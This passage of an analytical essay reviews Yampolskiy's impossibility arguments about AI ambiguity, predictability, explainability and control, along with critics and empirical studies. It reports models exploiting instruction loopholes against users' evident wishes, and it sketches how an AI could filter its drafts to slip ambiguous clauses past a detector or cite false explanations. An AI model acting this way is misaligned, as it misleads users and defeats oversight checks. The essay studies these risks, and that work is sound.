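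Howe and Yampolskiy offer no proof or experiment, and their mechanism supports only half of the law. It explains how a detector could help an AI write ambiguous sentences, but not why the detector would stop working, since an AI that imitates flagged sentences will tend to produce more sentences that the detector flags. To defeat the detector, the AI needs ambiguous sentences that it misses. Suppose the detector misses 15 in every 100. An AI that drafts 100 ambiguous clauses and uses only those that pass will have 15 left, and the detector will catch none of them. This filtering is closer to the original Goodhart's law. It requires the AI to recognise ambiguity without the detector's help and to test its drafts against the detector. A second detector that the AI cannot consult might still catch some of the clauses.

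The best evidence that models can exploit ambiguity comes from *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), which tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and versions of Llama and Qwen. The prompts gave the model a goal that conflicted with the user's and an instruction to comply with the user. In the simplest scenario, the model had to keep as many objects as possible, and the user asked for "some" of them. A model exploited the loophole if it handed over exactly one.

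The largest Llama model exploited the loophole in 318 of 480 trials, or 66 percent, and it still gave away only one object when it had 10,000. Gemini also tended to exploit the loophole, whereas Claude and the Qwen models generally gave more. The larger models all understood the request, since they answered correctly that the user wanted more than one object when the researchers asked them.

A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", which have two readings. In a card game, a player would earn 10 points if the card was diamond-shaped "and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. Claude held a heart-shaped black card with an H. It wrote out both readings and chose the one that gave it 90 points. The researchers swapped the payoffs in other trials, so a model that always read the rule the same way would gain nothing on average. Claude exploited these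 loopholes more than any other model, but missed many. A similar test with tax rules is harder to interpret, because many models inferred that the government would prefer people to pay less tax, so they may not have seen exploiting the ambiguity as going against its wishes.

These results fall between the two routes, because the models acted on the wrong reading but chose it to serve a goal. The researchers supplied that goal, so the experiment shows that models can exploit ambiguity when given one, not that they would look for loopholes unprompted. Choi and colleagues studied how models read instructions and did not test whether models write ambiguous contracts or headlines, which is the subject of the generalised Goodhart's law.

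### Asking, repeating back and referring

The simplest remedy is for the system to ask for clarification. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, doing so cut incorrect assumptions on AmbigQA from 0.81 to 0.28. But the conversations became more than twice as long, many questions were repetitive or irrelevant, and accuracy fell from 63.5 to 59.8 percent. Another strategy, DisPO, which asks more sparingly, cut incorrect assumptions only to 0.68, but accuracy rose slightly to 64.7 percent and the conversations were hardly any longer.

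Knowing when to ask is difficult. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks to test this in *AmbiK*. A robot should ask which of two mugs the user wants, because that is a matter of preference, but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. None of the methods they tried worked well, although the newest models they used were GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now old.

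Another remedy is for the system to repeat the order in other words before acting, which armies call back briefing. Jamie Freestone recommends it as a minimum safeguard in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, written for the Australian Army. The system must reword the order because repeating "eliminate the target with a bomb" word for word would leave both readings possible, while "I will drop a bomb on the target" would let the commander catch the mistake. Back briefing takes time, and as Freestone says, it can't guarantee that the system will then do what it has confirmed. Freestone gives no measured success rate.

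Physicists have built something similar for data analysis. Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, observe that code can run without error while nobody knows how the model interpreted the request. Before their system writes any code, it picks out up to three risky phrases and offers two readings of each, with a clearer wording. Another part of the system then describes what the finished code computes, so the user can compare this with their request.

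Howe and Yampolskiy suggest that a system should pass unclear cases to a person. This works only if the system can tell which cases are unclear. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, had a language model score each instruction for ambiguity in five ways and then combined the scores. The method classified 82.5 percent of instructions correctly with one of two small models and 70 percent with the other.

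The test had only 40 instructions, half of them ambiguous. The better model missed 3 of the 20 ambiguous ones, including 2 of the 5 whose ambiguity could endanger the patient. It also flagged 4 of the 20 clear ones. If 20 of every 1,000 instructions in an operating theatre were ambiguous, a system with the same error rates would catch 17 of them and miss 3. It would also interrupt the surgeon over 196 clear instructions, and surgeons might soon stop paying attention to it.

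Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a way for a model that moderates online content to refer cases to the policy's writers without a separate detector. The model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, it sends the case to the writers, who also learn that their text needs work.

Referral fails if no person sees the original wording. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant assumes the ministry should carry it out. The ministry's own assistant summarises the letter as an order, and the minister takes the lack of hedging as a sign of urgency. Nobody in this exchange gets the chance to clear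 up the misunderstanding, whereas people in conversation stop to fix one about every 1.4 minutes.

### Better models, same language

Freestone argues that natural language will stay ambiguous even as models improve. A programming language gives each expression one meaning, and a program has to state everything the machine needs. Natural languages leave much to context, and they evolved among people who were partly allies and partly rivals. Freestone would therefore give AI systems that take orders in English only tasks such as summarising and translating, and would have a person approve anything they do in the outside world.

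The point about language is sound, but misinterpretation also depends on the hearer. Even if English doesn't change, a hearer can get better at using context and at asking questions when the context isn't enough. Evidence from 2026 suggests that models can improve in this way. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, models recognised more ambiguity than they asked about, and the researchers propose rewarding clarifying questions in training. The DisPO result is a small sign that models can make fewer wrong guesses without losing accuracy. Freestone accepts part of this, and expects a model to misunderstand its user less often if it learns that user's preferences and way of speaking.

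Part of the argument survives, because even a better model doesn't know what the speaker has left unsaid unless it can infer it or asks. Misinterpretation should therefore become rarer but not disappear. That may be good enough for a kitchen robot, but Freestone thinks that even matching the error rate of human soldiers would be too low a standard for military use, partly because nobody can court-martial a machine.

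## Yampolskiy's impossibility results and their critics

The paper on ambiguity belongs to a series in which Yampolskiy looks for the limits of AI safety. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) notes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it. He says that researchers who want to control advanced AI have skipped this step, and that nobody has published a rigorous argument that control is possible even in principle. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, he describes his aim as finding out whether anyone can create "100% safe systems", and he answers that no one can.

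Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also cover the easier cases. But the easier cases may have a solution even if the hardest has none, and he agrees that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

Knowing about a limit early can save wasted effort. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant gives the example of databases spread over many machines. Engineers wanted these databases to give consistent answers, always be available, and keep working when connections between the machines failed. A theorem showed that they could not have all three at once, so they turned to designing systems that fail in the least bad way. But a mistaken claim that a problem is impossible could stop people from solving it. Yampolskiy quotes a warning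 from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it.

Ambiguity is a small part of this programme. Yampolskiy's 2024 book takes its title, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, from three other results, and none of its chapters is about ambiguity.

### Unpredictability

Howe and Yampolskiy say that their result is "in accordance with" two earlier ones, unpredictability and incomprehensibility, and promise to show that ambiguity contributes to both problems. In that part of the paper, they say only that the unpredictability of an AI that exploits ambiguity is a major risk. They don't mention explanations or spell out how ambiguity contributes to either problem.

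Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its goals, even if they know what those goals are. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision the system makes, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person.

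Chess illustrates the scope of this proof. A player who could predict every move of a much stronger program could play those moves and be just as strong, so the player must fail to predict some of them. But the player can still predict the next move when only one is legal, and can predict that the program will win even without knowing which moves it will make. The proof also overlooks prediction with tools. Someone who runs a second copy of the program on the same position may learn its next move without being good at chess, although running a copy of a dangerous system would have its own risks.

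The result does not depend on language and would apply equally to a system that received its goals in a formal code with one meaning per sentence. Ambiguity, by contrast, can make even a very simple machine unpredictable. A commander who tells a robot to "eliminate the target with a bomb" may not know what it will do, but can find out by asking how it understood the order.

Ambiguity makes the practical problem worse in one way. In Yampolskiy's account, people can know a system's goals and still be unable to predict its actions. If developers state the goals in English and the system interprets them differently than intended, the developers don't know its goals either.

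### Incomprehensibility

A superintelligence's explanation of its plans would help people only if they could understand it. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that for some decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. Suppose a neural network uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. The applicant would learn nothing useful from a list of all hundred with their weights. An explanation that cites only the two most important facts is easy to follow, but it leaves out 98 others that contributed to the decision and might have changed it.

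Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument. A useful explanation has to be shorter than a full copy of the system that made the decision, but must lose nothing relevant, like a compressed file. No method can compress every file without loss. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the eight can't be given a shorter string of its own. This proves that some strings are incompressible, but not that an AI's decisions are among them. Yampolskiy accepts that a system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but objects that it would then have to reject better ones.

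Incomprehensibility is the same difficulty from the listener's side. A chess program might justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves, and a good player could verify this. Other justifications could be too long or too complex for any human to understand. Yampolskiy compares the situation to that of a small child who asks where babies come from and is told that a stork brings them.

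Incomprehensibility differs from ambiguity, though the two arguments sound similar because Yampolskiy describes incomprehensibility as a failure of communication between an AI that encodes information and a person who decodes it. An ambiguous explanation has more than one reading, whereas the listener can't grasp any reading of an incomprehensible one. "We moved the cable because the bank was unstable" is easy to understand in two ways. A formal proof a million lines long has exactly one meaning, but nobody could keep it all in mind. Abbaschian places ambiguity at the stage where a speaker puts a meaning into words, whereas incomprehension occurs later, when the words reach someone who can't follow them. A listener can ask which kind of bank the speaker meant, but questions won't help someone who lacks the ability to understand the answers.

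Brcic and Yampolskiy add a result closer to the deliberate use of ambiguity. Many explanations fit the same decision, and someone who can't inspect the whole computation can't tell which is true. A dishonest system could reject an applicant because of their postcode but cite their income. This resembles misleading people with an ambiguous contract, except that the explanation's wording may be clear.

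### Four ways to stop a car

Ambiguity has a more direct role in Yampolskiy's argument about control. He rejects the idea of a machine that does exactly what people tell it to, partly because human languages are ambiguous. He also worries that orders may be contradictory or malevolent, and that a machine may follow them literally in a way nobody wanted. For example, a car told to reach the airport as fast as possible might ignore every speed limit. These other problems would remain even if human languages were unambiguous.

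He then distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The words, taken almost literally |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder | The words and some common sense |
| Aligned | Pulls in at the first rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet | A model of what the passenger wants |
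| Delegated | Stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because the passenger could use a workout | Its own view of what is good for the passenger |

With each step, the car relies less on the passenger's words and more on its own judgment. Under implicit control, it chooses where to stop. Under aligned control, it also infers why the passenger wants to stop. Under delegated control, it acts without waiting for an order, so there is no order to misread.

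The example has more to do with underspecification than with ambiguity. "Stop the car" has only one plausible meaning here, but the passenger hasn't said where or how soon to stop. More discretion isn't always safer, either. If the passenger has just seen a child run into the road, they want the car to stop at once, and heading for a rest stop instead may kill the child.

Yampolskiy argues that none of the four types guarantees both safety and control. His case against explicit control is a paradox: a machine ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. The paradox has little to do with ambiguity, and even requires one particular reading, in which the order refers to itself. An ordinary listener would ask "Disobey what?", and if the answer was "my next order", the paradox would disappear.

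Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by discussing Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. He replies that those wiser people would not be us, and that the AI would serve an improved humanity with different values and might have to alter or replace present humanity to do so. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that trade safety against control and guarantee neither, but he gives no separate proof for them.

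Yet a designer worried about ambiguity would choose these types. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to stop lets the driver choose where to pull over without giving up control of the whole journey. None of the four cars asks the passenger a question. Asking "Here, or at the next rest stop?" would resolve the ambiguity and leave the choice with the passenger, although there may not be time to ask in an emergency. Yampolskiy does say that some capacity to use human feedback may be desirable. Ambiguity is a good reason to reject literal obedience, but a machine can interpret orders sensibly, and ask when it can't, without taking over the decisions.

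### How strong the results are

Yampolskiy's survey with Mario Brcic, a 2021 preprint that came out in a journal in 2023, is more cautious than his own papers. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results into limits of deduction, induction, indistinguishability, tradeoffs and intractability, and note whether each has a proof. They judge the results discussed here as follows:

| Result | Kind of limit | Status |
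|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous communication | Induction | Proven "under strict assumptions" |
| Unpredictability of superhuman AI | Induction | Proven, but not rigorously, and the definition of "superhuman" is in doubt |
| Unexplainability | Deduction | Not proven |
| Incomprehensibility | Deduction | Yampolskiy's version not proven |
| Uncontrollability | Deduction | Proven, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions" |

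Yampolskiy himself later judged that one of the two results he and Howe compare with theirs is unproven. The unexplainability and incomprehensibility results are both flawed because they treat an explanation as a mathematical proof, which most explanations are not.

Hearers have to infer what a speaker means from limited evidence, which is a reason to expect misinterpretation and makes it somewhat reasonable to class the ambiguity result as a limit of induction. However, the Markov chain itself does not model any inference.

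Brcic and Yampolskiy also point out that the "Disobey!" argument covers only explicit control, and that it applies equally to people, including a person's control over themselves. A soldier could not obey that order either, yet armies still function. They leave open whether implicit, aligned and delegated control are possible. They conclude more generally that deductive impossibility results rule out 100 percent guarantees of safety, but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable.

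### The critics

There seems to be no published critique of Howe and Yampolskiy's paper, but critics have answered similar arguments, including a theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues on containing a superintelligence. The theorem rests on the halting problem, which shows that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If someone had a procedure that could tell whether any given program ever does something unsafe, they could take a harmless program, add an unsafe action at the end, and apply the procedure to the result. The new program acts unsafely only if the original program stops, so the procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

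In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge accepts the mathematics but denies that it makes safe AI impossible. No procedure can check every program, but engineers routinely reason about the particular programs they write, and can make them easier to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs, and CSER answers that designers could build one that doesn't. It grants that complex systems may still have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

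This distinction also weakens the argument from ambiguity. Perhaps nobody can guarantee that every English sentence will be clear to every hearer, but "Close valve 3" can be clear to an operator whose plant has only one valve with that number. The distinction helps less with a general-purpose assistant, because engineers can't choose what the public says to it the way they can choose which programs a system runs. They can only limit what the assistant does in response.

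Another participant in the LessWrong discussion says that the average proof on Yampolskiy's list relies on premises too strong for it to be very relevant to AI. The comment gives no examples, but they are easy to find. The unpredictability proof concerns perfectly consistent predictions, the proof about explanations requires complete accuracy, and the paradox requires obedience to every order. Someone who would accept less than perfect prediction, explanation and obedience can agree with all three results and still hope for a reasonably safe system.

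The same commenter observes that semiconductor factories have failures all the time, but these don't accumulate until everyone is dead, because people and automated systems notice and correct them. People correct misunderstandings in much the same way. A defender of the impossibility view replies that factories also depend on human workers, who would leave if conditions became too dangerous. An AI that could maintain itself without people would not be under that pressure, so safety would depend entirely on its control mechanisms.

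Underspecification may be a harder limit on written specifications than ambiguity. Suppose developers tried to sort every possible situation into harmful and harmless. They could list obvious cases, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, but to know the list was complete they would already need the definition of harm that the list was supposed to provide. Better wording would not solve this problem. But the argument only rules out a complete list, and people learn to drive safely without one.

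### Is partial safety enough?

Yampolskiy rejects anything less than perfect safety where the existence of humanity is at stake, writing that "there is no such thing as partial safety". People can learn from an ordinary accident and fix the system, but they could not do so after one that caused human extinction.

This answer applies to ambiguity only if misreadings lead to catastrophe often enough to matter, which, as with the armed robot, depends on more than the wording. Suppose that one in 100 instructions to a system that could cause a catastrophe is ambiguous, that the system misreads one in ten of those, and that one in 100 misreadings would be catastrophic. Then one instruction in 100,000 leads to catastrophe, and at least one catastrophe is almost certain within a million instructions. If checks catch all but one in 1,000 of the catastrophic misreadings, the risk over a million instructions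 falls to about 1 percent.

Partial safety would then be worth a great deal, although Yampolskiy could fairly object that a 1 percent risk of extinction is still far too high. The figure assumes that the checks fail independently of the system they check. A second copy of the same model may misread the order in the same way, and would then catch far fewer mistakes.
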